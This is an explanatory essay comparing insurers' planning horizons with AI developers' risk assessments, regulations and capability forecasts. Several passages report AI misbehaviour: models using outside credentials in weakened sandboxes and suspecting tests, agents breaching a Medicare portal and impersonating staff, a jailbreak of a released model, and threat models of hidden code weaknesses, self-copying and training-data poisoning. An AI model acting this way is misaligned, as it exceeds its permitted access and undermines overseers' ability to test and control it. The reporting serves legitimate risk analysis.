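| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Regular tests, or a model that reaches an alert or critical level | The tested model, with a margin for progress | Regularly | No dated forecast, but the alert level allows for progress |

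### Duties from Brussels, Sacramento and Washington

The European Union asks developers for more foresight than they ask of themselves. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the safety chapter, developers divide each severe risk into tiers. For example, a model that helps a novice make a known weapon might fall in a lower tier than one that helps experts design a new weapon. If none of a company's models has reached a tier, the company must estimate when one will. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions.

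This requires a developer to look ahead to when it expects to reach the next tier, whether that is four months or six years away. Norrvik's estimate of when coastal premiums will have risen by a third is also tied to an event rather than a fixed number of years.

The rule has weaknesses. Developers define their own tiers, so a company with only a few broad ones has few dates to estimate. It must say which safeguards each tier would need but not when they will be ready, which limits the use of estimating when the danger will arrive. Developers send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and have to publish a summary only where this helps to deal with the risks, so outsiders may never see the estimates or be able to check their accuracy.

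California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months by default or on another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The law doesn't require developers to forecast future models.

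The internal reports matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it. A rule that applied only to releases would not cover the period when such a model writes code for its successor.

| Rule | What starts an assessment | How often the developer renews it | Must it forecast future models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | A new model on the market, with lighter tests at set points along the way | At least every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions, and every 12 months for the framework | Yes, it must estimate when it will reach the next risk tier |
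| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially changed model, and internal use | Every 3 months for internal use, or another reasonable schedule, and every year for the framework | No |

When a company reviews its framework under the EU code, it must also consider how it expects to develop its models and how it expects people to use them over the next 12 months. The Solvency Capital Requirement has the same fixed horizon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to explain how it meets both sets of rules, includes risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

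President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, about three months after the accord was signed. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will have to start work before then. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord also encourages something similar to his company's use of embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's.

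### What Anthropic concluded in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with a coverage date of 15 July, covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and AI help with chemical or biological weapons. Unlike an insurer's ORSA, it is public, apart from some redactions.

In the part on misalignment, Anthropic lists eight ways in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as inserting hidden weaknesses into code or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. It argues that its models are unlikely to be able to do such things covertly, that its tests would probably have revealed severe and widespread misalignment, and that its monitoring would probably stop many of the remaining problems. It rates the overall risk "low". The previous rating was "very low", and Anthropic attributed the change to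 recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic's risk assessment includes Model 2, an internal model that the company has no plans to release. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest public line. But the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the misalignment part covers only risks from present models. That part does cover the possibility that a misaligned model today could corrupt later ones, for instance by poisoning their training data. The Solvency Capital Requirement has a similar limit, since it counts later effects only if they result from a shock that happens now.

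The "Looking forward" section of Anthropic's report takes up about one page of a discussion nearly 60 pages long. Anthropic lists as one limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, in which case even excellent evidence about Model 2 would reveal little about its successor. Mowshowitz shares this concern because a model that can weigh the consequences might behave well until it was confident that misbehaving would succeed. A weaker model's good conduct would therefore be poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave. He would like Anthropic to project future risks, though he accepts that the report, at 186 pages, is already long.

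The part on automated research gives readers more data for a forecast. Anthropic tests whether its models can find the causes of technical problems that its staff have already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview, from April. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. If scores kept rising at that rate, eight points every three months, a model would reach 85% in a little over eight months, around the end of March 2027. But Mythos 5, released between the other two, scored only 50.3%, so the trend is unreliable. The calculation is still useful because it gives a date the company could check later.

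A Risk Report goes out of date sooner when AI progress is faster. In an example in Anthropic's policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold effective scale-up. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold scale-up, and the company treats a doubling caused by AI's own research as a warning sign. In the scenario it considers most relevant to its decisions, AI research would become self-reinforcing and produce an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten billionfold within a year. The table assumes steady growth during the year.

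| Effective scale-up in a year | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 81-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 5.6-fold | 32-fold |
| 10 billion-fold | 316-fold | 100,000-fold |

At the ordinary pace, the six-month interval is stricter than the old fourfold rule, because models grow only threefold between reports. In the thousandfold case, the old rule would have required a new assessment about every ten weeks. The current policy still requires an earlier analysis of a significantly more capable model, but Anthropic itself judges whether a model qualifies.

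### From the August report to Mythos 5.2

On 1 September, less than seven weeks after the coverage date, Anthropic described a more capable model, Mythos 5.1, in a *System Card* (2026), the report of the company's tests that accompanies a release. Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind. The company rated the risk from automated research as low because the model remained much less capable than its human researchers. It also rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, and cited the August report to explain why it no longer said "very low".

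Another model followed on 9 November, released under two names with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic again rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, the model used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it more often voiced a suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

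These results are about Mythos 5.2. They don't show when a successor might become dangerous, and the better sandbox result doesn't guarantee that the next model will behave as well. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the new alignment assessment as a "delta", an update that focuses on what has changed.

A delta is quick to write, which suits Anthropic, since it released two new models within about three months of its Risk Report. But small changes can add up. If each of six releases were 10% more capable than the last, each change might seem insignificant, but the sixth model would be 77% more capable than the original. The regular Risk Report is supposed to catch this drift, but it can do so only if Anthropic compares the newest model with older ones and not just with its immediate predecessor.

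The earlier reports had looked ahead a little. Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview has a short section on extrapolating to future models. For its February report, the company asked staff how likely it was that Claude Opus 4.6, then its leading model, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools. This is a forecast, but it concerns better use of an existing model rather than the arrival of a new one.

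Outsiders needed almost as long to check the work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its review of the report's section on automated research on 8 May, when most of those three months had passed. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that it expected Anthropic to clarify that one staff member had never directly answered the question about the next three months. The review improved the evidence, but by then Anthropic had already assessed the more capable Mythos Preview.

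### Thirty-year leases

Some technology companies make financial commitments that will outlast dozens of these assessments. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports on the future spending commitments of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. These include data-centre leases of up to 30 years, equipment, energy and some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so the same group may sign a lease that runs into the 2050s and test its models against thresholds they could reach much sooner.

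Suppose a developer leases a data centre for $1 billion a year for 30 years, and its latest risk assessment is valid for six months. Only one sixtieth of the lease payments fall within that period, or about 3% of their present value at a 5% discount rate. The developer will make the remaining payments while running models it has not yet assessed, most of which it has not yet designed.

The comparison is partly unfair to the developer, because it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. It can also sign a lease without predicting what AI will do in 2056, just as Norrvik bought thirty-year bonds without forecasting every flood. The developer only needs to expect that somebody will want the computing power, and it may be able to sublet the building.

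A long lease can affect how a company responds to a later warning. A developer with leases costing $10 billion a year would pay $2.5 billion in rent during a three-month delay to a new model. If the delay also postponed income from customers, the board would have a strong financial reason to judge the model safe enough. An assessment limited to the present model would not reveal this pressure, although the company could foresee it when it signed the leases.

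US securities rules give investors some protection against such surprises. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and the rules require a company that does so to describe the material factors that make its shares risky. They set no time limit on those factors. Management must also discuss the company's cash needs over the next 12 months and, separately, in the longer term. Neither the company's own safety policy nor California's law requires it to separate the dangers of its models into short-term and longer-term ones.

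The filing and the Risk Report also cover different losses. A disaster caused by one of Anthropic's models would matter to shareholders through lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. Harm that the company never had to pay for, like the pollution in Roe's account of DuPont, would belong in the Risk Report but might cost the company too little to appear in the filing.

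## Will serious AI risks arrive within a planning cycle or after it?

AI developers look only months ahead, and how much that matters depends on when the harm comes. This section uses a five-year planning cycle, as in Norrvik's business plan, so a cycle that starts in December 2026 ends in December 2031. Some AI risks have already caused harm, while others may take decades to develop. People disagree most about what will happen if AI takes over AI research, and estimates for the main milestones range from 2027 to 2040. Carney worried about harm that comes after the plan ends. This reference's attempt to apply his argument to AI is largely its own.

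### How fast the models are improving

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In September 2026 the group estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November, higher than the earlier trend would have predicted. The previous record was 169, so the gain equals about four months of progress at the usual pace. The index measures general ability, so a high score doesn't by itself mean a model is dangerous.

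*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures skill at AI research, which developers treat as a possible danger. It sets eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient.

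GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as the experts. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, was 2.3 times as efficient, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. At the recent rate, their efficiency would quadruple between two Anthropic Risk Reports published six months apart. The doubling time could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months, so the increase over six months could be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 11.5-fold.

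A second measure in the same study, which ignores how much computing a model used, shows slower progress. The quality of models' final results doubled every 14.6 months, or improved by about a third every six months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching results that an expert could also reach. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions, and it found none that contained a truly new idea. The human solutions contained none either, so the test may not reward invention.

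The tasks were also tidier than most research because each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in four of them, two models became roughly half as efficient. The sample was too small to show that the drop was real, but the three-month figure may not apply to a developer's own laboratory.

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's February report, found that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI assistance had probably driven much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. If METR is right, better models are helping to build still better ones, and progress could keep accelerating.

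The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that change. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025, so the company may just have benefited from the same technique a year later. If so, each company's progress has sped up once, and the pace may now stay roughly constant.

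Even at a constant pace, models would gain about 70 more points on Epoch's index over a five-year plan written today. It is difficult to predict what such models could do, partly because current models' abilities are hard to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR conclude that models' research abilities are also getting harder to measure.

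### Most forecasters expected too little

Forecasts of AI progress made in 2024 and 2025 have mostly turned out too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared them with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and a reader who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well.

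Todd made the same mistake. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% in September 2026. If a developer had used this forecast in August 2025 to plan a new safeguard that had to be ready by the time models scored 90%, it would have expected to have until about 2030 but would have had only 13 months.

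A survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 produced what looks like the largest miss. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

These errors don't prove that today's forecasts are also too slow. Todd attributes many of his errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the previous year's faster trend would last, and says his forecasts improved once he corrected for this. Progress has also been at about 70% to 90% of the pace described in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid development.

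Most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. But forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass difficult tests.

### Dangers that have already arrived

Hacking is the clearest example of a danger that arrived quickly. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip points out that the International AI Safety Report discussed AI cyberattacks in largely hypothetical terms in 2025 but described real ones in 2026. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find weaknesses in software and write programs to exploit them. The company gave the model only to selected organisations so they could repair their software first.

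Outside tests broadly confirmed the jump. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports continued progress on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and estimated that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

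On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards against misuse. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that let users search for weaknesses in software. On 12 June the US government barred anyone who wasn't a US citizen from using either model. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak.

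The timing condition for sudden threats means that a hospital that reviews its software every three months and needs six months to replace an old system can be sure of being ready only if it has nine months of warning, but the public release came after nine weeks. Fable 5's safeguards presumably gave the hospital some extra protection, but the government acted on the jailbreak only three days after the release.

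An open-weight model, which anyone can download, is harder to withdraw. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified each weakness by studying the repair, which Firefox's developers had written but users hadn't yet received. An attacker who can do this can exploit the weakness until users install the update, however carefully the browser's makers assess their risks each year.

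AI agents, which act on a computer with little supervision, have also broken into systems on their own. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for Medicare data, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The breach was over by then, but the delay had kept the government from checking its other systems for similar weaknesses. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

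On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In October, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The agents were part of an outside company's alignment test, which was meant to find out whether AI behaves safely. Testing can therefore cause harm itself if the test environment isn't properly closed off.

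Criminals and spies are using AI more as well. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 27 reported cyberattacks with stated or suspected AI use in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. The AI itself carried out part of the attack in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. Because the list counts published reports, some of the rise may come from journalists and security firms looking harder for AI. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 cases since 2023.

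Defenders have also been disclosing more software flaws. Epoch AI (2026) calculated that notable organisations disclosed around 1,550 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Disclosure lets companies repair a flaw before criminals find it, but criminals can also use the disclosure to find the flaw if the repair is slow.

In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compares polls from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Three months is a short period, and a poll of individuals could miss attacks on companies. Still, the result is some evidence against the assumption that a dangerous AI ability immediately causes widespread harm.

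### Why larger effects could take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a long time will often pass between AI gaining an ability and that ability having an effect. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. Factory owners needed decades to gain the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They expect AI to change a great deal, but only as fast as people and institutions can adapt.

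Adoption could be slow. Suppose Norrvik buys a model that can assess a flood claim as well as a human expert. It still has to connect the model to old databases, decide who is responsible for mistakes, satisfy its regulator and persuade customers to accept the decisions. If that takes four years, the model won't affect employment until four years after Norrvik buys it, even if the developer has released many better models by then.

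Models also do worse at ordinary work than their test scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index. Epoch is a single research organisation, and an insurer or a shop might be easier to satisfy.

Even in AI research, models are improving slowly at some tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of experiments before anyone ran them. Since 2023, models have closed about half the gap between a crude guess and the best possible prediction. If the trend continued, they would have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030. That date falls within a five-year plan written today but far beyond the few months that an Anthropic Risk Report is supposed to remain valid.

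The comparison with electricity has limits, because a factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild, whereas a person can start using a new AI model in minutes. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026. But people can use AI often without their companies having reorganised around it.

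More importantly, some users don't have to wait for anyone else before adopting AI. A hacker needs no permission from a supervisor and can tolerate a tool that fails nine times out of ten. An AI developer can use a new model for its own research the day training finishes. The argument from slow adoption is therefore convincing for changes that require thousands of organisations to reorganise, such as large job losses, but it gives little reassurance about cyberattacks or the automation of AI research, which a single group can carry out.

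### What the forecasts are about

Forecasts of advanced AI often seem to contradict each other when they concern different events. In November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses the phrase for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking a typical person can.

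His co-founder Demis Hassabis has a higher standard for AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026) that he expects AGI within two to three years, so by late 2029.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a larger change, full automation, to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November 2026, he gave it about even odds of arriving by 2040. Legg and Erdil could both be right if an AI that matches a typical person appears in 2027 and businesses, robots and laws take another 13 years to catch up.

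Erdil also gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AI improves AI at a runaway pace until it is better than any human expert. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 10% a year. By comparison, Solvency II requires insurers to hold capital against losses with a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year. An intelligence explosion wouldn't necessarily be a disaster, but a developer that accepted Erdil's relatively cautious view would have good reason to prepare for one within its current business plan.

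Small changes in the assumptions can shift these dates considerably. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model. Its median date for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, because it assumes progress on their eight tidy tasks carries over to a large laboratory.

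These estimates are all about what AI will be able to do, and none gives a date for harm. The agent that breached the Medicare portal in June 2026 was not an AGI, so a firm that waited for AGI before preparing would have been too late for that risk. Other harms could come long after AI gains the relevant ability, because they depend on how people and institutions change.

### Risks that build up gradually

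Some of the most serious risks may never involve a sudden event. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government, even if no AI tries to seize power. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI fills more of these roles, these institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. For example, a government that collected most of its taxes from AI companies would depend less on the goodwill of its citizens.

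The losses could also reinforce one another. A company run largely by AI might spend its profits on lobbying for laws that favour it, and those laws might lead other companies to replace their managers with AI too. Each manager who hands over a decision may be acting sensibly, since the AI is cheaper and often better, but the paper warns that together these decisions could cause a permanent loss of control that nobody chose.

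One objection to this argument is that pensioners do little paid work, yet keep much of their influence because they vote and own property. People in an automated economy might do the same. But the judges, police officers and officials who uphold the rights to vote and own property today are mostly human. If AI took over their jobs as well, those rights would depend on institutions that no longer needed the voters' help.

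Another objection is that AI systems that faithfully served their users could warn them of the danger and help them avoid it. This would help more with decisions that one person can make alone than with problems caused by competition. A firm that kept its human managers might lose customers to a cheaper rival, so its owners could understand the warning and still ignore it, like Hardin's herders on the shared pasture.

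Slow adoption would also give voters and lawmakers more time to react. The mechanism in the paper is plausible, but it is supported by argument rather than measurement. The paper also doesn't establish how fast people would lose influence or whether they could regain it, which makes it hard to predict when the risk would arrive.

Skills can erode much sooner. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to spot bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction, but only 22.4% in the months afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients might explain part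 of the drop. If using the AI did weaken the doctors' skills, even a perfect test of the AI would not have detected it.

The same thing could happen at Norrvik. Suppose it has 100 claims assessors, gives most of their work to an AI system and stops hiring. Ten assessors leave each year. Norrvik needs at least 40 to process claims by hand if the system fails. It has exactly 40 after six years and too few in the seventh. If training a new assessor takes four years, Norrvik would have to start hiring again by the end of year three, when it still has 70 and nobody sees a problem.

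Norrvik would need to look at least five years ahead to catch this, because training takes four years and reviews are a year apart. It would also have to include the number of assessors in its assessment. Weekly tests of the AI system could show excellent results for six years while Norrvik lost the ability to manage without it.

Discounting makes the problem easier to overlook. Suppose the AI system saves Norrvik €3 million a year for ten years, but in year 12 it fails after a storm and the company loses €50 million because it has too few assessors left. Discounted at 5%, the savings are worth €23 million today and the loss €28 million, so the system is a bad investment. At 9%, the savings are worth €19 million and the loss €18 million, so it looks slightly profitable. A five-year plan, even at 5%, would show €13 million of savings and no loss.

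Individuals can face a similar trade-off. A lonely person may find an AI companion comforting every evening, while the friendships they neglect fade over several years. Someone who values immediate comfort much more than future friendship could keep choosing the chatbot, even if they would later regret it. A developer that tested each conversation separately for harmful content might not detect this harm.

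Another reason tests of one model miss gradual harms is that no single model or developer need cause them. Suppose five companies each supply AI to a fifth of a country's ministries, and officials gradually forget how to draft a law without it. Each company could truthfully report that most ministries don't use its product. Each could also replace its model every few months, so no model would be in use long enough to noticeably change anyone's skills. Someone would have to compare officials' abilities across all the ministries over several years to see the loss.

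The developers' policies don't assign that job to anyone. OpenAI excludes slow, reversible harms from its assessments to keep them manageable, but a harm could go unassessed until it had become difficult to reverse.

### Sorting the risks by arrival time

The table sorts the main risks by when serious harm seems likely, taking a planning cycle as the five years to the end of 2031. The placements are judgements, and several risks begin in one period but have their worst effects in another.

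| Risk | Likely arrival of serious harm | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using AI | Within the cycle | Attacks are already happening, and attackers can adopt new models quickly |
| Agents that break into systems without permission | Within the cycle | Several cases in 2026, though with minor direct effects so far |
| Loss of particular skills | Within the cycle | Possible signs within months in one group of doctors |
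| AI help with a known biological weapon | Disputed | The ability exists, but an attack also needs a person with the intention, materials and skill to carry it out |
| Runaway progress from automated AI research | Disputed | Rapid gains on research tests, but slower gains in the quality of results |
| A highly capable model escaping human control | Disputed | Depends on future abilities and on how well safeguards work |
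| Large job losses | Disputed | Abilities are growing fast, but organisations change slowly |
| Society's dependence on AI for essential work | Mostly after the cycle | Experienced workers can step in until enough of them have left |
| Loss of human influence over institutions | Mostly after the cycle | Requires changes across companies, governments and culture |

The timing of biological attacks is hard to predict. Mythos 5.1 can already help with a known weapon, but a successful attack using that help would be rare and could come next month or not at all. A developer has to prepare now because it can't count on a gradual increase in small attacks as a warning.

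The two risks in the last rows could arrive sooner. If AI automated AI research in 2028 and models then improved as quickly as in Anthropic's thousandfold scenario, companies might hand AI whole departments instead of single tasks. Changes that would otherwise take twenty years could begin to do serious damage before 2031. If progress slowed, job losses and runaway research might also arrive after the planning cycle. Cyberattacks would remain a risk within it, because attackers already have models good enough to help them.

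## How can one assessment catch both fast and slow risks?

An AI agent can break into a hospital's computers this month, while the hospital's doctors may take ten years to lose the skills that AI has replaced. The timing model used earlier for floods and hackers helps show how one assessment could cover both risks. A firm can be sure of being ready only if it looks ahead at least as far as its lead time plus its review interval, and the threat gives at least that much warning. The inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured the warning times and lead times of most AI risks.

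### The timing model with AI examples

Suppose criminals will use AI to break into hospital networks, and a developer could recognise this threat nine months beforehand at the earliest. The developer and the hospitals need six months to build filters and replace the weakest systems. That leaves three months to notice the threat, so the developer has to review its risks at least that often. If it reviewed them every six months, it might discover the threat with only three months left and finish the defence three months late. As with the attack on Norrvik's computers, a longer horizon would not help.

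Suppose hospitals are running out of doctors who can read scans without AI, and training replacements takes five years. A health ministry that reviews the problem once a year has to look at least six years ahead. More frequent reviews would hardly shorten that horizon, because training takes up five of the six years.

An assessment that looked six years ahead every three months would catch both fast and slow risks, but it would waste a lot of work. Suppose the study of fast risks takes two months of staff time and the study of slow risks takes ten. Doing both every quarter would take 48 months of staff time a year, while doing the short study every quarter and the long one once a year would take 18. Anthropic has found that testing too often leaves less time for testing thoroughly, so splitting a single assessment into two parts on different schedules would probably improve it as well as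 save staff time.

### Reassessing when something changes

A firm can respond to changes in its risks between scheduled assessments without writing a full one every week. Article 45 of Solvency II requires insurers to repeat the ORSA "without any delay" after any significant change in their risk profile. The amended text on EUR-Lex keeps this duty even for the small insurers that may otherwise do an ORSA every two years. The original Solvency II law, *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), sets a similar rule for capital. Insurers must calculate their Solvency Capital Requirement at least once a year, monitor it continuously, and recalculate it without delay if their risks depart significantly from the assumptions behind the last figure.

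Article 45 doesn't define a significant change. The PRA regards it as good practice for insurers to state in their policy what would trigger an extra ORSA. Norrvik might choose a fall in its surplus from €80 million to below €40 million, the failure of a reinsurer, or the purchase of another company. Its staff could check for all of these every Monday, which would cut the review interval for these risks from a year to a week. Without such a list, managers might spend the first month after a reinsurer failed debating whether the failure was significant.

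AI developers can use capability as a trigger for reassessing risks, and the leading companies already do this in different ways. In the tests by Jaffe and Sherburn, the research efficiency of the leading models began to double much faster after December 2025. A developer that reassessed its risks at each doubling would then have done so more often, without changing its rules.

Amodei wants a law requiring an assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supports this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). If training took three months and internal use another two, the first assessment would come five months before the model's release. But the developer can't test a model it hasn't trained, so this assessment would have to be a forecast.

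A trigger works only if somebody notices the change. People might not notice that criminals have found a new use for an old model, or that a model can do better than its test score suggests. One safeguard is to let each conclusion expire. Norrvik's home policies, for example, end after a year, and Norrvik then has to decide again whether to insure the house, even if nobody has noticed a new problem.

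A developer could similarly rate a model's risk as low until 1 June, or until it gives the model more powerful tools, whichever comes first. If it had not finished a new assessment by then, it would have to restrict the model. Under an ordinary schedule, the model could stay in full use until a late review was finished. But staff might rush to renew the low rating the day before it expired, especially if thousands of businesses relied on the model. A mild restriction, such as accepting no new customers, would reduce the pressure to rush.

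### Building a defence before the warning

If the threat to hospitals gave four months of warning instead of nine, a defence that takes six months to prepare would be two months late even if the developer noticed the threat on the first day. The only solution is to shorten the lead time by doing some of the work in advance.

The table shows the chance that a defence is ready in time when a threat gives nine months of warning, assuming the threat is equally likely to appear at any point between two reviews.

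| Review interval | Six months of work left | Three months left | One month left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 months | 25% | 50% | 67% |

A developer that had already done five of the six months of work could therefore review its risks every six months and still be sure of being ready. It might strengthen the security around its models, test its filters and agree with hospitals on whom to call in an emergency.

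Some of this work would be wasted if the threat never appeared. Suppose the work costs $10 million and a successful attack would cause $500 million of damage. The work is worth paying for if it reduces the chance of such an attack by more than two percentage points. But the developer might not pay if the hospitals would bear most of the damage.

Preparing early also leaves room for mistakes about the lead time. Alek Westover makes this point in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project. He criticises a plan under which a developer would stop development only if it failed to convince outside auditors that a model is safe. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. In the hospital example, a six-month defence that overran by half would take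 nine months and use up all the warning.

### Working back from failure

Triggers that catch sudden changes will usually miss gradual ones, so somebody has to look for slow risks on a fixed date. If Norrvik's claims rise by 2% a year, the change in any single year won't be significant. Similarly, a hospital won't call an emergency meeting each time an experienced doctor retires.

A narrative scenario like those insurers write for the 2050s can help catch both. Suppose that in 2027 hospitals let AI read routine scans. In 2029 they close half their training posts for scan readers, because the AI makes fewer mistakes than the trainees. By 2033 most of the experienced readers have retired. In 2036 the AI company finds a dangerous flaw and withdraws its model, and hospitals can't read urgent scans for weeks.

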